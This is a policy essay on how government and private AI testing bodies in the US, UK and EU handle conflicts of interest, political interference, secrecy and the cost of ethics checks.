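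Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can't demand redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. But according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no records of it, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something, but not what the engineer said.

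Apollo's assessors must tell OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected to this requirement and to the assessors' lack of access to the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Even so, an employee with bad news is less likely to share it if the company is told about the conversation beforehand.

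Goodfire studies what happens inside models, and its findings will mainly go to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz likens this to contract work, and says OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. Goodfire may be an excellent partner for OpenAI, but a government shouldn't count its work as independent oversight. Accenture, one of Anthropic's other evaluators, raises a similar question because it also sells services built on Claude. Any such programme needs rules on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes both.

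### CAISSI between the Commerce Department and the White House

CAISSI's parent department exists partly to help American industry grow. The centre has also lacked a steady leader to defend its findings. After the department dropped Collin Burns in April 2026, Chris Fall took charge and resigned about three months later (Mitchell, 2026, *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*). An official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. Arvind Raman, director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) only since the end of June, became the centre's acting head. The department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks but hadn't done so by early November.

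Control of the centre also seemed to be shifting to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported on 12 October that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press, in the story ABC News carried, that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

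Supporters of the move argue that the centre has had expertise without influence. According to Transformer, the government's decision to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models offline came out of a struggle among people close to the president. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. The centre's testers might have had more say in those discussions if they had worked nearby. Supporters also think the centre could get more money if it were more prominent.

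However, the White House promotes AI at least as strongly as the Commerce Department does. On the home page of *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the White House says that America is in a race and intends to win it. In September the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Kratsios was a managing director at Scale AI before returning to government in 2025, so he should at least stay out of the centre's dealings with that company.

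An informal arrangement is worse than a formal one because it leaves no record of who can change a finding. If the White House wants to work closely with the testers, it could let them brief officials directly but have only the head of the centre sign each technical result. Officials who disagree could attach their reasons but not edit the result. This would give the centre much of the influence that supporters want without giving political staff control of its tests.

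If an oversight body doesn't publish its own findings, the developer may end up describing them. When the export controls on Anthropic's models ended after about two weeks, the company said that the centre's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That may be accurate, but outsiders can't easily check it because the centre has stopped publishing its own assessments.

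### Where else the centre could go

The AI Security and Innovation Act, the bill in Congress that would write the centre into law, also calls for a study of moving it out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or to a separate agency within the department. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or War departments, according to Transformer. Each option would have some benefit, but most of these agencies also want something from AI developers.

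| Home | What the centre would gain | What else that home wants |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, its present home | Scientific colleagues and experience with technical standards | Growth for American industry, as part of the Commerce Department |
| A separate agency within Commerce | Its own head and a clearer budget | The same, since one secretary would still be in charge |
| White House | A voice in major decisions | American leadership in AI, and success for the president's policies |
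| Energy Department | National security resources | Good relations with AI companies, with which it has a supercomputing agreement |
| Pentagon | Knowledge of military uses | Models it can buy and use freely |
| State Department | Experience of diplomacy | Foreign customers and allies for American technology |
| An independent commission | Leaders with fixed terms | Fewer competing aims, though it would still need money from Congress |

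Housing the centre in the Pentagon would do the least to separate oversight from purchasing, because the Pentagon buys models from the developers that the centre tests. The Energy Department has a milder version of the same conflict.

An independent commission is the best option in theory, but its independence would have limits. President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner, in June 2025. A commission could also take years to set up, and the centre already struggles to keep staff. A separate agency within the Commerce Department is probably the most realistic improvement. The secretary would still have a conflict of interest, but would find it harder to quietly overrule a director who was legally responsible for the findings.

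Purchasing is easier to separate from oversight than promotion is, because no staff have to be transferred. A department can bar its testing team's managers from approving AI contracts and require its buyers to accept the team's results unchanged. The official who bought the model also shouldn't control the testers' budget or career advancement.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain hasn't separated oversight from promotion either. AISI developed in a department that also tried to attract AI investment. By September 2026 the AI minister was serving in both the Cabinet Office and the department for business, innovation, science and trade, according to the address on a letter from the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. According to Transformer, AISI has more influence across government than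 CAISSI, partly because of links like this.

Leung's two jobs suggest that closeness to political leaders needn't ruin a testing body, since AISI has kept publishing. But that closeness could become uncomfortable if a prime minister wanted a developer's investment, and no law protects AISI's findings or its access to models. In September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. The White House was then pressing American developers to make Britain wait. By 3 December ministers were telling MPs that AISI had "strong relationships" with developers, including Anthropic, and was still testing models before release (UK Parliament's *USA* (2026)).

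The EU has better legal protection but mixes duties in a similar way. When the Commission set up the AI Office in 2024, it assigned some units to enforce the AI Act and others to support AI research and innovation. The Commission also wants AI companies to invest in Europe.

The AI Act partly addresses conflicts of interest with a scientific panel of independent experts. Under Article 68, members must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone, and each must publish a declaration of interests. The panel can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a serious risk across the EU. The Commission then decides how to respond.

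CAISI and AISI could easily copy the public declarations, but applying the independence rule to all their staff would be much harder. The rule covers ties to providers of any AI system, not just frontier developers, so a professor who advises a small medical AI company could fail it. This is reasonable for a panel of part-time advisers, because the Commission can choose them from universities across Europe. Full-time testers who can break a frontier model's safeguards are much rarer. An overseer could hire some testers from industry, with recusals, and have an outside panel that meets the stricter standard review their most important results.

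### Private auditors with a government licence

If a government can't hire enough testers, it could license private organisations to audit developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted a bill, the Great American AI Act, that would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. CAISI would license and supervise "independent verification organizations". Frontier developers would have to use a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations, according to Transformer. When Transformer described the bill, its sponsors hadn't introduced it in full but had tried to pass parts of it separately.

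In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary system in which developers would choose among private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. A developer that met its chosen body's standards would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Ball argues that several bodies could try different methods and compete on cost and technical standards. His proposal includes safeguards to stop them from competing by lowering their standards.

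The proposal would bring in people who won't work for a government salary, and private bodies could change their tests faster than an agency can change its rules. But if developers choose and pay their auditors, a strict auditor can lose customers. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a US banking regulator, faced a similar risk. It relied on fees from the institutions it supervised, and some of them could switch to another regulator. One of these, Washington Mutual, supplied about 12% to 15% of the office's revenue and failed in 2008. Congress then abolished the office. An AI auditor with three clients of equal size would depend even more on each one, for a third of its revenue.

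Factories in Gujarat, India, had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. In a field experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a remedy on a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to check some of the readings. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

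The researchers made these changes together, so the result doesn't show which one mattered most. A pollution reading is also easier to check than a judgment about whether a model is safe. But the evidence is unusually strong because the factories differed only by chance. All the changes could work in AI. If six developers each paid $5 million a year into a fund, they would provide $30 million a year, three times CAISSI's annual appropriation, and CAISSI could choose the auditors.

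Random assignment is harder with few auditors. If five organisations were qualified, and two had sold services to a developer in the last two years, only three could audit it. A licence could require auditors to disclose such sales and bar them from selling other services to a company while they audit it. Apollo, for instance, would have to choose between selling its monitoring product, Watcher, to a developer and auditing that developer. Some good organisations might refuse a licence on those terms. The government could keep more of them by paying enough for audits that they don't need the other sales.

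## Checking that the safeguards are kept

A recusal or a job ban does little if nobody would notice an official breaking it. Neither the official nor the company that gained will report the breach, and a lenient test result looks much like an honest one. An overseer therefore has to decide in advance who will look for breaches and what records they will have.

### Who can find a breach

| Who | What they can do | What they need |
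|---|---|---|
| An agency's own ethics officials | Compare an official's holdings with her assignments before any harm occurs | Current lists of both, and technical help |
| An inspector general, the watchdog inside a department | Read the department's files, demand documents from companies and refer crimes to prosecutors | Protection from dismissal |
| The Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Compare agencies and report to Congress | Agencies that cooperate |
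| A congressional committee | Hold hearings and compel testimony and documents | A majority willing to use these powers |
| A court | Order disclosure or overturn an unlawful decision | Someone with a right to sue |
| Journalists and campaign groups | Publicise what they find | Registers, documents and sources |
| Whistleblowers | Describe what never reached the files | Protection from retaliation, and someone to tell |

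The formal powers of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) are weaker than they look. In 2002 GAO sued for the names of industry representatives who had met Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force. A judge dismissed the case without deciding whether GAO was entitled to the names, and GAO didn't appeal. When GAO later examined DOGE, two agencies also challenged its authority.

Britain and the EU have similar bodies with fewer powers to punish. The Prime Minister's Independent Adviser can investigate ministers but can only recommend a penalty, and the European Ombudsman can inspect the Commission's files but can't force it to comply. Publicity sometimes works faster, as when Matt Clifford decided to resign from ARIA two days after a committee chair's public letter.

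### The American watchdogs since 2025

President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, four days after taking office. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. Eight of them sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that he had broken the law. She declined to reinstate them because he could give notice and dismiss them again, so the law gives an inspector general a month's warning at best.

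In February 2026, Senator Warren's office asked 16 inspectors general to investigate whether former lobbyists in their departments had worked on matters affecting their old clients. Eight of the 16 were acting inspectors general, including the one at the Commerce Department, which houses the AI testing centre. An acting inspector general can do the job well, but one who hopes for the permanent post has a reason not to anger the president, who makes the nomination. A tester who hopes for a job at a developer has a similar reason not to anger that company.

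Trump also dismissed David Huitema, the head of the Office of Government Ethics, about two months into a five-year term. After him, Veterans Affairs Secretary Doug Collins and then Trade Representative Jamieson Greer ran the office alongside their main jobs. The office can't investigate crimes and is most useful when it objects to a senior official's arrangements before the official starts work. A cabinet member is badly placed to object to a colleague's arrangements.

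Federal whistleblowers take complaints of retaliation to the Office of Special Counsel. Trump dismissed its head, Hampton Dellinger, in February 2025. A district judge reinstated him, but an appeals court let the dismissal take effect while the case continued, and Dellinger then dropped his suit. The Government Accountability Office has kept working, but the term of its head ended in December 2025, and the president nominates the successor.

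Congress hasn't filled the gap so far. In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026), Representative Zoe Lofgren, then the committee's senior Democrat, said that the Commerce Department had produced no documents and hadn't formally answered any of her requests in nearly two years. Her party was in the minority, so it couldn't issue subpoenas. Democrats will gain that power in January 2027, after their victories in the midterm elections. The law firm WilmerHale predicts in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) that the new majorities will use hearings and subpoenas, and will probably ask how staff changes have affected the testing centre's independence. The firm advises companies on such inquiries, so it has an incentive to predict many of them, but the forecast is plausible.

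### How often officials face prosecution

Section 208, the criminal law against acting in a matter that affects one's own finances, rarely leads to prosecution. The Office of Government Ethics surveys prosecutors each year and usually lists about a dozen cases or fewer under all the criminal conflict-of-interest laws combined, in a federal civilian workforce of more than two million. The low number could mean that officials mostly obey, that nobody catches those who don't, or that agencies deal with breaches by reprimand, but the survey doesn't show which.

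The case most relevant to AI is that of Lester Crawford, who ran the Food and Drug Administration in 2005. Crawford and his wife had owned shares in companies it regulated, including PepsiCo, while he led the agency's working group on obesity. He pleaded guilty to two misdemeanours in 2006 and received three years' probation and a fine of about $90,000.

A fine of that size deters people only if they expect to get caught. Take the engineer whose stock would gain $15,000 from one decision. For a $90,000 fine alone to outweigh the gain, she would have to think her chance of paying it was more than one in six. Most officials also fear disgrace and the loss of a career, so the comparison understates the deterrent. Still, an overseer should put more effort into detecting breaches than into increasing penalties.

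### A minimum public record

Outsiders can check an overseer only if it publishes enough for them to compare people's interests with the work those people do. It needs to publish at least the six items below.

| Item | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interests | Public for senior officials, confidential for most others | Public for ministers and many senior officials | Public for commissioners and the AI Act's scientific panel |
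| Recusals | Public in nominees' ethics agreements, otherwise rarely | Occasionally, as for Clifford | Rarely |
| Waivers, with reasons | Mostly available on request, some online | No direct equivalent | No direct equivalent |
| Meetings with companies | No general register, though lobbyists report which agencies they contacted | Quarterly lists for ministers and the most senior officials | Lists for commissioners and managers |
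| Secondments from companies | No complete list | No complete list | No complete list |
| Who decided each matter | Rarely clear for a model test | Rarely clear for a model test | Formal decisions name the Commission, not the staff |

The EU has the best public records of meetings and the US has the best records of waivers, but all three publish far more about senior officials than about the people who test models. The US record became less complete in May 2026, when the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website describing testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, according to Transformer.

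Publishing everything about every tester would be a mistake. In 2012 Congress ordered agencies to put about 28,000 senior officials' financial disclosures online. An independent review warned that this could expose them to identity theft and foreign intelligence services, and Congress dropped the requirement for most of them in 2013. A testing body can avoid much of this risk by publishing a short entry for each test that uses job titles. For example:

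- **Matter:** test of Developer A's new model for help with biological weapons, 3 to 14 March.
- **Tester:** former employee of Developer B, who left in 2024 and holds no AI shares.
- **Who decided the result:** head of biological testing, who has no ties to any developer.
- **Recusals:** two testers who used to work for Developer A.
- **Meetings with Developer A:** four, with dates.
- **Changes after the developer saw the draft:** one flaw lowered from "serious" to "moderate", with the reason.

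The last line is probably the most useful, because it would show where a tester might have softened a finding to please a future employer. If a company objects that some entries reveal a launch date, the overseer can withhold those entries until the launch.

### Forty decisions are too few

It is tempting to skip the paperwork and check whether officials with conflicts actually favour companies. Few overseers make enough decisions for that.

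Suppose that in one year, officials with a conflict of interest made 20 of an overseer's 40 decisions and favoured the company in 14 of them (70%). Officials without a conflict made the other 20 and favoured the company in 10 (50%). The gap of 20 percentage points looks like strong evidence of bias.

If the conflicts made no difference, the best estimate of the favourable rate for everyone would be 24 out of 40, or 60%. The standard error of the gap between two groups of 20 would then be

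√(0.6 × 0.4 × (1/20 + 1/20)) = 0.155, or 15.5 percentage points.

The observed gap is only 1.3 times that, and statisticians usually look for about twice. If conflicts had no effect, the chance of a gap at least this large in either direction would be 33%, according to Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 10 points in the opposite direction to 50 points in the observed direction.

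The result doesn't show that the officials were impartial either. If the true rates were 70% and 50%, a sample this small would miss the difference at least three times in four. With 10 favourable decisions out of 20 in the unconflicted group, the conflicted group would need 17 out of 20 (85%) for the exact test to give a p-value below the usual 5% threshold. The overseer would need about 93 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 20 percentage points. At 40 decisions a year across both groups, that would take more than four and a half years, and most of the staff and all of the models will have changed by then.

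Even with 186 decisions, the result might be misleading. Because former company staff are the best testers, a manager could give them the hardest models, which might fail more often. Former company staff would then look strict even if they were lenient. The patent office study worked because it covered about a million applications, and examiners received them more or less at random.

An overseer with few decisions should therefore examine how officials reached them. One log entry showing that a recused tester opened her old company's file is enough to show a breach, without a statistical test. A second reviewer can also provide useful evidence from a few cases. Suppose a tester without ties repeats five of the 20 conflicted tests without seeing the first results, and in two of them finds a serious flaw that the first tester missed. The overseer can then ask about those two omissions. Both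 people tested the same models, so the difficulty of the models can't explain the difference. The first tester may have an innocent explanation, such as having less time, but the overseer can check that too.

### The halt to CAISI's published assessments

In June 2026 the Trump administration told the testing centre, then called CAISI, to stop publishing reports on the models it tested. The order became known through unnamed sources who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, as Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports. The sources described a pause while the government carried out the president's June executive order on AI, and named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who had ordered it.

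The reported reason was officials' growing fear that people could use advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The White House didn't confirm this. Its spokesperson told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. A struggle over responsibilities may also have played a part, since some officials thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

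Members of both parties criticised the halt. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the centre's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid insecure models. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick to reply by 1 September with a justification for the halt and the loss of two directors. Khanna also asked whether the centre would keep testing Chinese models for propaganda. Under Trump's own AI plan, the centre was supposed to do that research and publish evaluations as appropriate.

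Other members of Congress had already asked about the export controls that took Anthropic's models offline in June. In a letter (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), they asked who had prepared the evaluations behind the decision and whether the department had tested every developer's models against the same standard. A published record of who decided each matter would already have answered the first question.

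The halt was only partial. On 17 July, CAISI (2026) published an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published six days later, covers a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. ABC News reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, which may be true of the months after July but is not true of July itself.

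Both July reports assess Chinese models. The written findings on Kimi K3 give only a group average for the leading American models, without naming them. The centre had also published little about American models before June, though its predecessor issued joint reports with Britain on an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model in late 2024. The centre had completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations by May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*, but the public has seen few of them.

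As a result, a US agency publicises the weaknesses of American developers' foreign rivals and says little about the developers it depends on for access. This suits the American companies, but there is no sign that they asked for it, and OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before the halt became public. Security concerns could explain part of this, because the American models were better at hacking. But the Kimi K3 report shows that CAISI can publish scores, methods and the failure of a safeguard without giving attackers instructions, and Britain's AISI has published tests that name Anthropic's models. Security concerns justify withholding details of an attack, and perhaps delaying a report until the developer fixes the flaw, but not leaving out the result.

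In August the Commerce Department removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy, along with commitments not to suppress, delay or alter data, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The letter concerns census and economic data, but the policy applies to the department's agencies, so the testing centre's findings have presumably lost these protections too.

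### Checking work that has to stay secret

Some of this work should stay secret, including the exact test questions. Outsiders can still check parts of it, as a lawsuit over the White House's framework for reviewing models has shown.

The campaign group Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August 2026 and sued on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the government is deciding which AI products reach the public without any visible legal basis. The government reached an agreement with the group in September but declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total.

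It did have to describe them. In such lawsuits, agencies normally give the court an index that lists each document they withhold and the legal reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the index lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The public therefore knows that a written framework exists.

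The government cites three exemptions for the framework, covering classified information, material that another law protects, and internal deliberations. The claim that it is classified is surprising, because the June order classified the process for benchmarking models, not the framework. The exemption for deliberations could cover earlier drafts, but it looks weak for a final version that officials discussed with companies in August. A judge can read the documents privately and decide, but this is slow. Adam Marshall writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* that the backlog of information requests reached a record in fiscal 2025, and that many reporters now use the law only for book-length projects.

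Congress can be faster when an agency cooperates. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), five Democratic senators asked which officials judge a model's risk, whether outside experts take part and how a company can appeal. They requested a public answer, with a classified annex if necessary. An overseer could use the same format for every secret test. The public part would identify the model and give the result, the names or job titles of those who decided, and any recusals. Members of Congress and staff with clearances would read the rest. But a member who finds something wrong in the annex can't tell voters what it is.

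Control over secret work also needs to be shared. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency helps set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists criticised this overlap. The director also decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. A second official, from an agency that doesn't buy the models, could review each decision without making anything public.

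The centre could also publish a digital fingerprint of each finished report, which is a short code computed from the file. Any later change to the file would produce a different code. A court or committee that later obtained the report could use the code to confirm that nobody had softened the findings after the testers signed them. Publishing the code would reveal nothing useful about the report's contents. But the code can't show whether someone pressured the testers before they signed.

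### What compliance costs

Suppose an overseer has 50 staff and a budget of $15 million, of which it spends $8 million on testing. It adopts the following checks:

| Check | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Six hours per person for disclosure forms and training, at $100 an hour | $30,000 |
| An ethics official and some help with logs and the public record | $250,000 |
| Independent repeats of a tenth of the testing | $800,000 |
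| Total | $1,080,000 |

In this illustrative example, the checks cost about 7% of the budget. Nearly three-quarters of that pays for repeated tests, which would also catch honest mistakes, so an overseer might want many of them even if none of its staff had ever worked for a developer. The checks that serve only ethics cost $280,000, or less than 2% of the budget. Nobody has measured how many biased results such checks prevent, but a single missed flaw in a widely used model could cost far more than the checks do.

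The greater harm may be that some people never apply. Someone from a start-up may have to value shares that have no market price, pay a lawyer, wait months for clearance, and accept the risk of prosecution for a mistake on a form. These burdens are heaviest for people with complicated finances, who in AI often have the most recent experience of building models. An agency with four experts in biological weapons can't easily replace one who decides the job isn't worth the burdens.

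The best test of this argument comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency. In 2005, after reports that some of its scientists had taken consulting fees from drug companies, the agency banned such work and told all staff to limit or sell their drug and biotech shares. Staff protested, and the final rules that August applied the toughest limits on shares mainly to senior officials. In a survey the next year, nearly 40% of the scientists doing hands-on research said the ethics rules had led them to look for other jobs or consider it.

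Threatening to leave is much easier than leaving. A later survey of NIH scientists found that their ties to industry had fallen sharply without a measurable loss in research output, which suggests that experts already in government will tolerate more than they say they will. The case is less reassuring about recruits, because the survey couldn't count people who never applied, and a government scientist in 2005 wasn't giving up the kind of equity that AI researchers hold.

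Checking also seems to deter few people from becoming officials, relative to how much it reduces leniency. In Kalmenovitz and colleagues' model, the extra detection that halved leniency reduced the supply of willing officials by only about 4%. An agency that oversees AI could lose a larger share, because its candidates have better offers elsewhere.

An overseer can deter candidates less without weakening its rules. It can give each candidate a written answer about her shares and likely recusals within two weeks, before she resigns from her job, and pay for a lawyer to help with the forms. It can also ask for a much shorter disclosure from staff who never see a developer's model or help to buy one. If ten candidates a year each needed $5,000 of legal help, the overseer would spend $50,000 a year, probably much less than the cost of leaving one specialist post empty for six months.
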